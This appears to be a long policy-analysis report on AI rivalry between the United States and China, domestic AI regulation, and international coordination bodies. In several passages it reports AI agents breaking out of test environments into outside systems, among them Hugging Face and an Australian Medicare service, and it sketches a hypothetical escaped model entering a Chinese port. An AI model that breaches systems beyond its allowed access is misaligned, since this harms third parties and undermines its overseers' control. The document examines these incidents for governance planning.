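The first assumption is harder to dismiss than Abiri suggests. A small gap in test scores is weak evidence of what would happen if AI started to speed up its own development, when a lead of a few months might be decisive. Rapid copying is also a problem for his own remedy, because strict American rules would delay a dangerous capability only until a less careful country reproduced it. The car industry is an imperfect comparison because manufacturers had decades to adapt to environmental standards.

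He mainly asks whether deregulation makes a country safer, and his answer could be right even if rivalry doesn't cause deregulation. He writes that the idea persists because it suits companies that want freedom and politicians who want simple stories. On this account, rivalry is an excuse for deregulation, which weakens the case for a merged axis.

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, warn that a country which races could be overtaken anyway, provoke a war, or lose control of its own AI. Their clearest link between rivalry and regulation is the last danger. They hold that very capable AI can be built faster without regard for safety, so a race rewards whoever spends less on safety, and no world government exists to stop this race to the bottom. They add that an AI race would encourage secrecy and make joint safety research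 harder.

Leopold Aschenbrenner made the opposing case in 2024, arguing that a country with a healthy lead could use some of it to work on safety, and then negotiate international rules from a position of strength. Rendall and colleagues reply that this assumes China would not attack first and that the winner would choose to slow down. They see little sign that the Trump administration would do so. Their reply does not refute all of his argument, because a country that is barely ahead has even less time for safety.

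Commercial competition could also produce much the same race to the bottom, because two American companies can compete with each other even while the United States and China are on good terms. A future with little rivalry between the two countries could therefore still have weak rules, especially if companies persuade the government that stronger ones would hurt growth.

Rendall and colleagues also doubt that the two countries are fully racing yet. China does not appear to be trying to beat the United States to superintelligence, and the US government has repeatedly loosened its export controls, for example by letting Nvidia sell its H200 chips to China under certain conditions. A government driven mainly by fear of China would be unlikely to sell it chips that could help it catch up. Supporters of the sales answer that keeping Chinese developers dependent on American chips is a way to win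 the race. Since rivalry with China can justify both selling chips and withholding them, it is a poor basis for predicting what a government will do.

The paper cites research by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concludes that American actors created almost all of the narrative that China is racing to superintelligence. Much of the lobbying behind it comes from technology companies. Some of the causation may therefore run in reverse, with companies that want lighter rules encouraging fear of China. Perceived rivalry and weak rules would then occur together, but better relations with Beijing would not necessarily bring stronger rules, since the same companies could find another argument against them.

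### Public opinion and the race argument

A survey experiment could test part of the causal chain by describing an AI safety rule to all respondents, adding a warning about China for a randomly chosen half, and comparing the two groups' support for the rule. A search of research preprints found no experiment with this design, so there is no effect size to report.

Related studies suggest that the wording of a message affects support for AI regulation. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) cites an experiment by Heinrich and Witko in which messages about AI replacing jobs raised support for regulation among people who knew more about technology. According to *Understanding support for AI regulation* (2025), support tends to rise when people learn about specific risks and also depends on ideology and trust in institutions. A warning about China might lower support for rules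 in general but raise it for rules against model theft.

*Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) compared seven countries and found the strongest public support for regulation in China, Britain and the United States. Support is therefore relatively strong in both of the main rivals, though it might be stronger still without the rivalry.

The missing experiment would need about 1,560 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a five-point drop in support for a rule from 55%, at the usual 5% significance level. Even a clear result would apply to voters and not to ministers. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll of September 2026, reported by The Straits Times, 55% of Americans said it would be good to slow AI development, and their government signed a voluntary accord less than two weeks later. The race argument may influence rules by some route other than public opinion.

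### When rivalry tightens state control

On 16 October 2026 China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that a company would need permission to deploy a restricted model overseas, but foreigners could still use it through a website or an app. Technology already published as open source would be exempt. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) adds that companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance until the final list takes effect.

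The commerce ministry said one aim was to prevent misuse. The exemptions suggest that this is not the main aim, because a criminal abroad could still misuse a model through an app or download an open model. The draft is better suited to keeping valuable technology in China.

American chip controls work in a similar way. According to an analysis from an AI governance centre at Fudan University in Shanghai, chips sold to China must first pass through the United States for testing, which has made China worry about tampering and hidden access. The analysis also mentions a White House memorandum on "adversarial distillation", in which a rival trains its own model on the outputs of an American one. Each measure gives the state more power over its own companies and gives the other country a new reason for suspicion, so rivalry and this kind of control can strengthen each other.

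The NSA's role under the June order is harder to classify, because early access to a model that is good at hacking helps the government protect hospitals and banks but might also help it attack a rival. Fear of China may not be the main motive. Criminals could use such a model too, and *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* links the new controls to cybersecurity.

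### Control for advantage and control for safety

A planner can ask of any rule whether it would still apply to a dangerous system that never left the country, and whether the government would still want it if its rival disappeared. Both answers should be yes for a safety rule, and both are usually no for an export control. The scores below are rough judgements.

| Measure | Control for national advantage | Control for safety |
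|---|---|---|
| Reporting duty in the 2023 order | Low | Medium |
| US conditions on chip sales | Medium | None |
| US order of June 2026 | Medium | Low |
| US accord of September 2026 | None | Low |
| China's draft export controls | High | Low |

Some measures serve both purposes. Protecting a model from theft keeps it from both terrorists and foreign governments. Officials who learn to inspect AI companies for an export licence could use the same skill to enforce a safety law. The two scores will therefore be related, but they can move in opposite directions. For example, the Trump administration ended the reporting duty in January 2025 and restricted sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China in April. It relaxed the restriction that summer.

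A single score for domestic control would hide rivalry's opposite links to control for advantage and control for safety. Suppose control for advantage has a correlation of 0.6 with rivalry, and control for safety a correlation of −0.6. If both vary equally, their average has no correlation with rivalry, and a planner would conclude that rivalry makes no difference to domestic policy when it strongly affects both parts. The evidence for the negative link is weaker than for the positive one, because governments usually name the rival their export controls target, while the repeal of safety rules has several possible causes.

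Separate scores also make a race scenario easier to interpret. A state that directs its developers in order to beat a rival has strong domestic control, but that doesn't mean that anyone is checking the models for safety.

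## Strong national AI rules without international coordination

A single axis for domestic regulation and international coordination leaves out a future in which several states regulate AI strictly at home but agree on little with each other. This could happen among hostile powers because they don't trust each other, or among friendly ones because each prefers its own rules. Parts of this future already exist. The European Union, China and South Korea all have binding AI laws, but they have no common agreement on what the most advanced developers must do.

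### Three sets of binding rules

The EU's AI Act entered into force in August 2024 and applies in stages. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview lists nine banned practices, such as social scoring and emotion recognition in workplaces. Eight bans have applied since February 2025. The ninth took effect on 2 December 2026 and covers systems that generate child abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent.

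The Act also covers general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. Developers must document these models and publish a summary of the training content. If a model may pose "systemic risks", its developer must also address dangers such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, as the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) explains. The Commission's AI Office has enforced these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate models and order changes. WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. A spokesman quoted in Cornelißen's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* ("EU threatens AI providers with model recall", 2026) said the Commission can also recall a model in extreme cases.

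These powers reach American developers because the scope clause, reprinted in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), covers any company that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August. By November the Commission was asking OpenAI and Anthropic how many safety incidents they had had and what they had changed since, according to Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026). Campaigners complained in an open letter that the most demanding duties rest on developers' own declarations. The Office has few people to check these declarations. In July it had 34 staff on regulation and compliance and 38 on AI safety, according to Soares's *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement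 Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (2026).

The EU has postponed another large part of the law. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), or Digital Omnibus on AI, moved the duties for high-risk uses such as hiring and credit scoring from August 2026 to December 2027. The duties for AI inside regulated products now start in August 2028. The official reason is that technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Gao (高, 2026) reports in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* ("EU AI regulation enters the phase of real enforcement") that by March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight member states had told the Commission which office would be their contact point. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and thinks they only gave Brussels more time. The postponement did not change the enforcement date for general-purpose models.

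China regulates AI mainly through separate rules for particular services. Its rules on recommendation algorithms took effect in March 2022, those on synthetic media in January 2023 and the Interim Measures for generative AI in August 2023. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, leads enforcement. A company whose chatbot could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and file its algorithm with the authorities. It is also responsible for what the chatbot produces, including politically forbidden content. The Interim Measures apply to China's frontier developers only when they offer a service to the Chinese public, so they do not cover a model that a company keeps in-house or offers only abroad.

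South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. The science ministry can inspect companies and order them to correct or suspend a service, according to DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in South Korea*. Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026) states that safety duties apply to models trained with at least 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. That threshold is ten times the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk. No model anywhere met it in September 2025, The Asia Business Daily reported, though the government expected some soon. The law firm Shin & Kim puts the maximum fine at 30 million won, or about $20,000. *South Korea sticks with draft AI-law decree, pledges flexible management* (Yoo, 2025) reports that the ministry refused to suspend the duties but promised not to impose fines for a time.

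| Jurisdiction | Main enforcer | Reach over frontier developers | Strength of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | AI Office for general-purpose models; national authorities for most other uses | Any developer that sells there, but few are based there | Strong powers, little used so far |
| China | Cyberspace Administration | Domestic developers, when they launch public services | Strong, mostly over content |
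| South Korea | Science ministry | Only the largest models | Moderate powers, weak penalties |

Only China has both firm control and several leading developers on its own territory. The EU's power over OpenAI comes from the value of the European market, so OpenAI could escape most of that power by leaving the market. The EU is also an agreement among 27 countries, and it counts as one jurisdiction here only because it has one law and one main enforcer for frontier models.

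These cases show that strong domestic rules can exist without much international coordination, and that hostility is not the only cause. The EU and South Korea are on good terms but have different thresholds and penalties. Three cases are weak evidence of how common the combination will be, and no evidence of whether it would last with more capable AI. The AI Office has had its powers for only four months. A serious accident could push governments towards common rules, or lead each to close its market to foreign models. The EU does not seem to want the present arrangement to last, since Uuk describes it renewing its push for a global pact through the G7, the G20 and the United Nations.

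### The cost of separate rules

A developer that sells in all three places must satisfy three regulators, each with its own tests and paperwork. Lee and Nam (이 and 남, 2026) report in *EU AI법 집행 본격화…"국내 영향 제한, 대응은 필수"* ("EU AI law enforcement begins in earnest") that Korean companies expect little extra effect at home from the European law but must prepare for it if they expand abroad. Shim (심, 2026) reports in *AWS "한국 AI 기본법, 글로벌 규제의 참고 사례"* ("AWS: Korea's AI Basic Act is a reference for global regulation") that the cloud company AWS argues differing national rules discourage investment in AI. AWS would benefit from lighter or more uniform rules, but the compliance costs are real and fall hardest on small companies, which have fewer sales to spread them over.

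Companies can also abandon a small market more easily than a large one. South Korea requires some foreign AI companies to appoint a local representative, but only if they exceed certain thresholds, such as a million daily Korean users or $662 million in total annual revenue, according to the US government's International Trade Administration. This spares smaller foreign companies a cost that might keep them out, but it also leaves the ministry without a local representative to contact if one of them causes harm.

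Even a domestic regulator may struggle to say who is responsible. In *어디까지 고영향 AI인가…AI기본법 적용 현장서 혼선* ("How far does high-impact AI extend?"), Kim (김, 2026) quotes a Korean lawyer who finds it unclear which company has which duties under the Basic Act, and who sees gaps in the procedures for compensating people when an AI agent causes an accident. If the model's developer, the company that built the agent and the victim are in three different countries, each country's regulator may also lack evidence held by the other two.

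### Can market size replace a treaty?

Governments may not need to coordinate, because a large market's rules can spread without an agreement, as the EU's charger rule did. The legal scholar Anu Bradford named this the Brussels effect. Strict rules can also spread when other governments copy them.

Whether a company follows strict rules everywhere depends largely on the cost of making a second version of its product. In an invented example, compliance costs 30, and selling the strict version in lenient countries would reduce profit there by 40.

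| Situation | Profit in the strict market before these costs | Extra cost of a second version | Gain from one strict version | Gain from two versions | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The rule needs only a filter | 100 | 10 | 30 | 60 | Two versions |
| The rule needs different training | 100 | 80 | 30 | −10 | Strict version everywhere |
| Different training, smaller market | 60 | 80 | −10 | −50 | Withhold the product |

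Rules on labels and forbidden topics should spread poorly to other countries, because a company can switch a filter on or off by country. Rules that change how a company trains or tests a model should spread better. If a developer finds a dangerous ability while preparing for a European launch, that finding applies to the model wherever it is released. However, the developer could still launch elsewhere first and do the European tests later.

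Company behaviour supports both sides. Soares reports that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI signed the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models, while X signed only the safety and security chapter and Meta did not sign. Signing is better evidence that a company wants to sell in Europe than that it has changed what it does elsewhere. Companies can also respond by withholding products, as Meta and Apple did with some AI features.

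American pressure may weaken the effect further. After the EU announced an €890 million fine for Google under a different law, President Trump accused it of "robbing" American companies and warned of "a very big price". EU officials might avoid using their powers if fines on AI developers led to tariffs. In *A Proposed Scheme for International Diplomacy on AI Governance*, Bayer (2025) writes that the EU's global influence is in doubt as the AI Act loses support among EU officials. She still expects Europe's market size and regulatory expertise to give it some influence.

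### Copying the words more than the rules

South Korea is the best example here of one government learning from another. According to Park's *Emulating Brussels but Recalibrating in Seoul* (2026), its law initially moved towards an EU-style framework covering AI in general, unlike the sector-by-sector American approach. Park attributes this partly to the incentives of the leading regulatory agency. Korean officials then wrote much weaker rules. IAPP's *South Korea's AI Act designed to be all roar no bite* argues that the ministry deliberately limited the law to as few companies as possible, for instance by not adding to the list of high-risk uses. The maximum Korean fine is hundreds of times smaller than the EU's. Counting countries with an "EU-style AI law" would miss this difference.

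All three jurisdictions now require labels on some AI-generated content, but the others did not simply copy the EU. China's labelling duties took effect years before the EU's, although the EU had proposed its own in 2021. *A Global Comparison of Schemas, Transparency, and Interoperability in Public-Sector AI Registers* (2026), a study of official lists of government AI systems, explains that similarity is weak evidence of copying because governments may face similar administrative problems or draw on the same widely circulating ideas.

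In *Policy Convergence and Divergence Across National and Within Regional AI Strategies*, Faveri and Bhasin (2026) coded the goals, methods and principles in 74 national AI strategies. Of these, 71 supported research and 68 included ethical AI, but only 23 included human rights goals and fewer than 30 focused on laws and regulation. Governments have therefore adopted similar language without agreeing on how to make developers follow it.

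The study left out strategies that were not in English or not public. It measures how similar the strategies are but does not trace who copied whom. It also charts yearly totals, which rise when more countries publish, so the high overall counts are better evidence of agreement than the trends. A country can also regulate strictly after publishing a vague strategy, since a strategy isn't a law.

The policy scholar J.P. Singh sees more borrowing between countries. In *AI's shadow global governance*, published in Arab News, he says his team analysed strategies from more than 70 countries using topic modelling, which groups documents by the words they tend to share. EU members cluster together, as do Latin American countries, and Spain belongs to both groups. Singh thinks that "something like global cooperation" may already be taking place. But countries could also share topics because they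 face the same problems. Imitation also has limits for frontier AI, because the United States and China, which have most of the leading developers, cluster with no other country in his results.

### A model released from a third country

Suppose a company in country C trains a model that can find and exploit software flaws. Countries A and B ban the model, but C does not, so the company publishes the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) for anyone to download.

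The bans still have some effect. Cloud providers and app stores in A and B stop offering the model, and law-abiding businesses avoid it. Suppose 1,000 people worldwide would use it for attacks over the internet, including 200 in A and 200 in B. If the bans stop half of the people in those two countries, 800 attackers remain. They can attack A's hospitals from any country, so A and B have reduced the danger by only 20%. If every other country adopted the same ban with the same success, 500 attackers would remain. If C had prevented the release, none of them would have the model, at least until somebody stole it or trained another like it.

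A's law might formally apply to the company in C, as the AI Act would if the company placed its model on the European market. But a company with no sales, staff or property in A can ignore a fine. A recall order can shut down a model on the company's own servers, but it can't retrieve copies. The European Union acknowledges in its 2026 amendments that what it can reasonably expect a developer to do about misuse depends partly on how the developer released the system.

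Legal restrictions do little to stop model weights from spreading. In 2024, for example, Meta's licence for the image-reading versions of Llama 3.2 withheld usage rights from people and companies based in the EU, while others could download the weights. European businesses had good reason to obey the licence, but criminals who obtained a copy did not.

National rules work much better when the harm happens where the AI is used. If an employer in country A rejects job applicants with a biased system, A can inspect the employer, compensate the applicants and ban the system, wherever its developer is based.

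| Risk | How much national rules alone can reduce it |
|---|---|
| Unfair decisions by local employers or lenders | A lot |
| Dangerous features in a model that a company runs on its own servers | A lot if the company needs the market, otherwise little |
| Deepfakes | Somewhat: local companies add labels, but foreign propagandists need not |
| Cyberattacks with downloaded models | Little |
| Loss of control during a test abroad | Very little |

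These are rough judgements, but the July break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's models illustrates the last row. It happened days before the AI Office could start issuing fines. Gao reports that Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's work on the AI Act, complained that the EU learned of the break-in from a company blog post. The Office can now demand answers after such an incident, but preventing one would require access to foreign laboratories while developers are testing their models, or a foreign government willing to inspect on Europe's behalf.

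A government that expects this future should therefore budget differently from one that expects a treaty. Domestic inspectors would still protect workers and borrowers. Against cyberattacks, the government would get more from securing hospitals and power grids, because it could not count on other countries to keep dangerous models off the internet.

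## Great powers that cooperate while leaving AI developers lightly controlled

Rival governments may also talk about AI, and even reach agreements, while at least one of them cannot or will not control its own developers. The United States and China came close to this in 2026, when they promised to warn each other about AI incidents while the US president resisted new rules for American companies.

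### The agreement of September 2026

American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in 2024, with modest results, according to Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025). In May 2026, President Donald Trump and President Xi Jinping agreed in Beijing that their governments would hold a dialogue on AI (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026). The first session was part of a round of trade talks in September (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent pressed for an incident channel that month, although his department does not supervise AI developers.

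Xi then made a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September, and both governments published the results. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) quotes the American terms, and *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (Xinhua, 2026) gives the Chinese ones.

| | White House | Chinese government |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogue | Talks on risks and benefits | Talks on risks and benefits |
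| Next meeting | By November | In November |
| Incidents | A "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" | A communication channel for AI-related incidents |
| Name of the technology | "Super intelligence" (SI), which it said both sides had agreed to use | Artificial intelligence |

Neither version defines what counts as an incident. Bessent had earlier mentioned runaway AI agents as one of the risks on which the two sides wanted a shared view, according to Sing Tao Daily's *中美將於深圳重啟AI安全對話* ("China and the US to resume AI safety dialogue in Shenzhen", 2026). The countries also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication between their armed forces (ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, 2026).

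### What happened in November

On 10 November Bessent said that the leaders' next meeting, in Shenzhen, would advance the dialogue. He expected the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen for about an hour on 19 November (Ng, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, 2026). Xi called for closer coordination against AI's safety risks, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). Bessent was more specific the next day, saying the leaders had agreed that AI should not carry out major military actions on its own (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

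Only one government has reported that result, as Xinhua's account of the meeting does not include it. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) adds that neither side has explained how the commitment would work.

It is unclear whether the promised round of the AI dialogue also took place. Neither Xinhua's account nor Bessent's reported remarks mention a separate session or the opening of the incident channel. On 24 November, a photo caption in the Chinese outlet Caixin still described the dialogue as due that month.

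### Trump on rules at home

On the morning of 24 September, hours before he and Xi spoke at the White House, Trump posted that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is". He claimed that China wanted the same and added, "Our guardrail is the DOJ [Department of Justice]!" (Associated Press, in Naharnet's *Trump says China, US both opposed to AI guardrails*, 2026). Xi then said that both countries had a responsibility to keep AI under human control. The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) interpreted this as some openness to setting boundaries, though the remark did not commit China to any particular rule.

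Earlier in September, Trump acknowledged a need for some AI regulation without saying what it should contain, according to *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (Superville and Tang, 2026). But on 29 September he said that he did not want to work with Xi on governing AI, because doing so would make it harder for American companies to build better products than Chinese companies. Senate efforts to draft AI legislation had stalled by then, according to KSL's *Trump says working with Xi on AI would hurt US companies* (2026).

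This was three days after his own government had announced the dialogue and the channel. Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, concludes that the administration's public stance and its private diplomacy do not fully match. They may be more consistent than they look, because an alert line between governments places no duties on American companies, while joint rules would. If Trump sees it that way, his reluctance to regulate at home limited cooperation to forms that don't bind developers, rather than preventing it.

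### A partial example

China does not fit this scenario well, because its AI companies already face binding rules. Of the two powers, only the United States controls its developers lightly, and even its government has more influence than its laws suggest, since the White House reportedly decided in July who could use the newest models. The United States is therefore better described as unwilling to control its developers than as unable to. The difference would matter in an emergency, because a government that has chosen not to act can change its mind in a day, while one without inspectors or legal powers may need years to acquire them.

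The cooperation is also limited. A dialogue between two governments falls far short of CFG's standard for international agreement, which requires binding restrictions in many countries. A planner using that standard would record weak American control, no agreement and continuing rivalry, which is the "weak governance" end of the merged axis. The year 2026 looks like a mixed future only if talks and hotlines count as partial cooperation.

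Rivalry is hard to score too. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in overseas data centres. Yet Xi met Trump at the airport, which Ng says he had not done for any other foreign leader since taking power in 2012. Trump told Xi there would never be a problem as long as the two of them were in charge, but a scenario set in 2040 can't rely on their friendship.

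### What each kind of agreement requires at home

A government can keep some international promises without any power over its developers, but other promises depend completely on that power. The middle column below is a rough judgement.

| Agreement | What a government must be able to do at home | United States and China, late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Humans make major military decisions | Command its own armed forces | Agreed, according to Bessent |
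| Officials share methods for testing models | Employ people who can test them | Bessent expected it |
| Each side warns the other of incidents | Find out quickly what happens inside companies | Agreed, without details |
| Developers stay within agreed limits | Order a company to stop | Not part of the agreement |

The most specific commitment reported from Shenzhen needs the least domestic regulation, because soldiers already take orders from the state. The incident channel needs more, since a government cannot report an incident it has not heard about. Limits on developers need the most, and a president who promised such limits without the power to enforce them would risk involuntary defection.

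Domestic control therefore seems to limit how far useful coordination can go. A state with strong control can still break its promises, as the Soviet Union did when it breached the biological weapons treaty. If this is right, futures with strong control and little coordination should be fairly common, as should those with weak control and shallow coordination. Weak control with deep coordination should be rare, or at least short-lived, because either the developers would break the agreement or the government would take the powers to enforce it.

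A government may also use diplomacy in place of law. Announcing a dialogue places no new requirements on companies, and ministers can point to it when voters ask what they are doing about AI. The American evidence for this is weak, because Trump named the Justice Department as his guardrail and played down cooperation with Xi. Britain is a better example because it has put off its AI bill while it seeks an international compact.

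### Following one incident through the channel

Suppose an unreleased model escapes from an American company's test environment and enters the computers of a Chinese port. Something similar happened in June 2026, when an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian Medicare statistics service during an internal exercise. OpenAI reported no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

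The company can best understand the break-in because it has the model's logs. The port's engineers see only an intruder, which could be a runaway model, a criminal or an American spy.

Next, the company has to tell Washington. The 2023 reporting duty is gone, and the voluntary review in Trump's June order would help little once a model has escaped during testing. A state law might require a report, but only to a state agency, which does not run the channel to Beijing. Managers who fear lawsuits, or who are not yet sure what happened, have reasons to wait. Still, some companies would come forward. OpenAI and Anthropic have both disclosed that their agents broke into other organisations' systems, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked the UN Security Council in September for fast, shared incident reporting.

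American officials must then decide whether the incident is serious enough for a call. EconoTimes found no public statement of who would staff the channel, what should trigger an alert or how either side should respond. It cites Christopher LaRoche, who wrote in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that without shared criteria a government could mistake a technical accident for an attack.

Some invented probabilities show how much the company's duty to report could matter.

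| Step | Reporting is voluntary | Reporting is compulsory |
|---|---|---|
| The company understands the incident in time | 80% | 80% |
| It tells the government in time | 50% | 95% |
| Officials decide to call and reach the right people | 90% | 90% |
| Beijing gets a warning | 36% | 68% |

Silence also carries information. Suppose Beijing at first considers an accident and a deliberate attack equally likely, and assumes that an attacker would never call. If p is the chance of a warning after an accident, then after hours of silence the chance that the break-in was an accident is

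(1 − p)/(2 − p)

That is 39% if reporting is voluntary and 24% if it is compulsory. Without any channel, silence would not be evidence either way, and the figure would stay at 50%. Chinese officials, who are used to a state with more power over its companies, may assume that the US government always knows what its developers are doing. They would then read too much into silence on the channel and could mistake an accident for an attack.

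A phone call might not settle the matter either, because a government that had ordered the attack could call and claim it was an accident. American officials would be more convincing if they could show parts of the logs, but they might need the company's permission to get them. EconoTimes also cites Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, who suggests starting with limited exchanges of technical information that reveal nothing sensitive. Beijing would also want the model shut down, and Washington might only be able to ask the company to do it.

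Reporting could also fail in China. The Interim Measures don't cover in-house models, so the government might not learn of an escape during testing unless another law required a report. Even if it did learn of one, it could choose not to disclose it.

### Can talks come before domestic powers?

*Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement* (Mills, 2026) reports that an American official compared the US-China channel on AI to the Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow. The superpowers agreed on that hotline in June 1963, about two months before they signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty, so a modest arrangement can come before a more demanding one. But each government owned its missiles and could expect to know if it had launched one, whereas a private company may know about an AI incident before its government does.

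Talks might help close that gap by giving officials a reason to ask for new powers. A Treasury secretary who has promised China prompt warnings will be embarrassed if he learns of an incident from a newspaper, and may then ask Congress to require companies to report incidents. Yuyuan Tantian's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* ("What will the China–US AI dialogue in November discuss?"), from a commentary account linked to Chinese state television, calls for the two countries to settle which incidents they must report, how quickly, and what follows if one of them fails. The two governments would also find it difficult to meet such terms without placing a matching duty on developers. The article adds that governments need a record of past incidents to learn how the risks develop.

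Gilad Abiri, who criticizes deregulating to win the AI race, wants talks between China and the United States to cover domestic rules directly. In *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* ("What should the China–US AI dialogue discuss next?"), published by Caixin, Abiri proposes that the two countries discuss what developers must do before they release a system.

So far there is little sign that talks have had this effect. The United States abolished its reporting duty eight months after the Geneva meeting, though that followed a change of president. The agreement of September 2026 is too recent to judge. Senator Ted Cruz said that month that he hoped to advance AI legislation after the November elections, in which Trump's party suffered losses. If Congress passes a reporting law in 2027, the cause could be the talks, the election or the break-ins. A law that copied the channel's definition of an incident, or set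 its deadlines to fit the channel, would be much better evidence that diplomacy had led to domestic control.

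## Allied blocs and universal agreements compared

The United States and China, the two leading AI powers, are the only members of the incident channel they agreed on in September 2026. Pax Silica, a US-led group that tries to secure supplies of chips and other AI inputs, had 24 members by June 2026, but China was not one of them. Pax Silica shows more coordination by number of members, but a planner worried about war between the United States and China would give more weight to the incident channel.

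Allied blocs coordinate among friendly states and leave out their rivals, while universal agreements are open to all states and include the rival great powers. Rivalry should give allies a reason to pool chips, intelligence and standards, but make it harder to reach any rule that would bind both the United States and China.

A single score can hide this difference. Suppose ten states form two hostile blocs of five, with one great power in each, and every state has an AI agreement with each other member of its bloc. Then 20 of the 45 possible pairs of states have an agreement. If instead seven of the ten, including both great powers, sign one treaty and the other three sign nothing, 21 pairs have an agreement. Counting pairs gives the two worlds almost the same score, although the great powers have a treaty with each other only in the second. The British scenarios of 2026 have a similar problem,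 since their top cooperation score goes to standards that only allies share.

### The main bodies in late 2026

The United States belongs to several groups that leave out China. One is a network of government AI institutes that began in November 2024 with nine countries and the EU. Its members compare methods for testing advanced models and have run joint tests. In December 2025 the network dropped "safety" from its name and became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

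The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, has written a treaty on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Countries outside Europe can join, and the United States signed in 2024 under President Biden, but the treaty binds only states that ratify it. It excludes national defence and most research on unreleased systems, so it would seldom apply to a frontier model still in testing.

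Pax Silica is newer and concerns trade more than safety. Socialist Voice's *Pax Silica* (2026), an article in a partisan Irish paper, lists the December 2025 signatories as the United States, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel. Six months later it had 24 members, and 35 countries had endorsed a joint statement on AI, according to Prokerala's *AI security* (2026). Its projects include $50 million for an AI logistics platform in Panama. *PaxSilica AI Alliance Grows to 24 Nations* (2026) reports that Washington sees AI as an economic driver rather than a technology to constrain, so the group's growth is weak evidence about rules for developers.

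China has founded its own international AI body, following Premier Li Qiang's July 2025 proposal for a global AI cooperation organisation, which Gizmodo's *The U.S. May Change Strategy in Its Battle With China* describes. On 16 July 2026, 29 countries, including Russia, Brazil, Indonesia and Pakistan, signed the agreement that sets up the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in Shanghai. China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026) presents WAICO as a push to shape AI governance outside the UN system, although the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, attended the signing. Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) reports that the agreement commits WAICO to the purposes of the UN Charter and to the aim of AI that is "beneficial, safe and fair", but mentions no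 limits on developers.

The UN has a scientific panel of 40 experts and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where governments and others discuss policy. The General Assembly appointed the panel in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, and only the United States and Paraguay voted against. The American representative called both bodies a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence", according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* (2026). When the Dialogue first met, in Geneva in July, participants called for inclusive governance and practical measures, but Xinhua's *Global conference calls for building inclusive, beneficial AI governance system* (2026) reports no binding result.

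| Body | Members | Subject | Legal force | US and China | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network of AI institutes | Nine countries and the EU at its start | Testing advanced models | None | US in, China out | New name since December 2025 |
| Council of Europe convention | European states and others, including Canada and Japan | Human rights, democracy and the rule of law | Binding on states that ratify | US signed, China did not | Open for signature since September 2024 |
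| UN scientific panel | 40 experts, serving all UN members | Evidence on AI | Advisory | US voted against it, China for it | First report in July 2026 |
| UN Global Dialogue | Open to all UN members | AI governance in general | None | US objects to it | Next session in New York, May 2027 |
| WAICO | 29 founding countries | Cooperation, development and governance | A treaty that creates an organisation | China in, US out | Founding agreement signed in July 2026 |
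| Pax Silica | 24 countries | Supply chains and economic growth | Political declaration | US in, China out | Still expanding in June 2026 |

None of these six has the full support of both great powers. The UN bodies are open to all countries, but the country with the most frontier developers rejects them. A planner should therefore record separately whether a body is open to all countries and whether both great powers have joined it.

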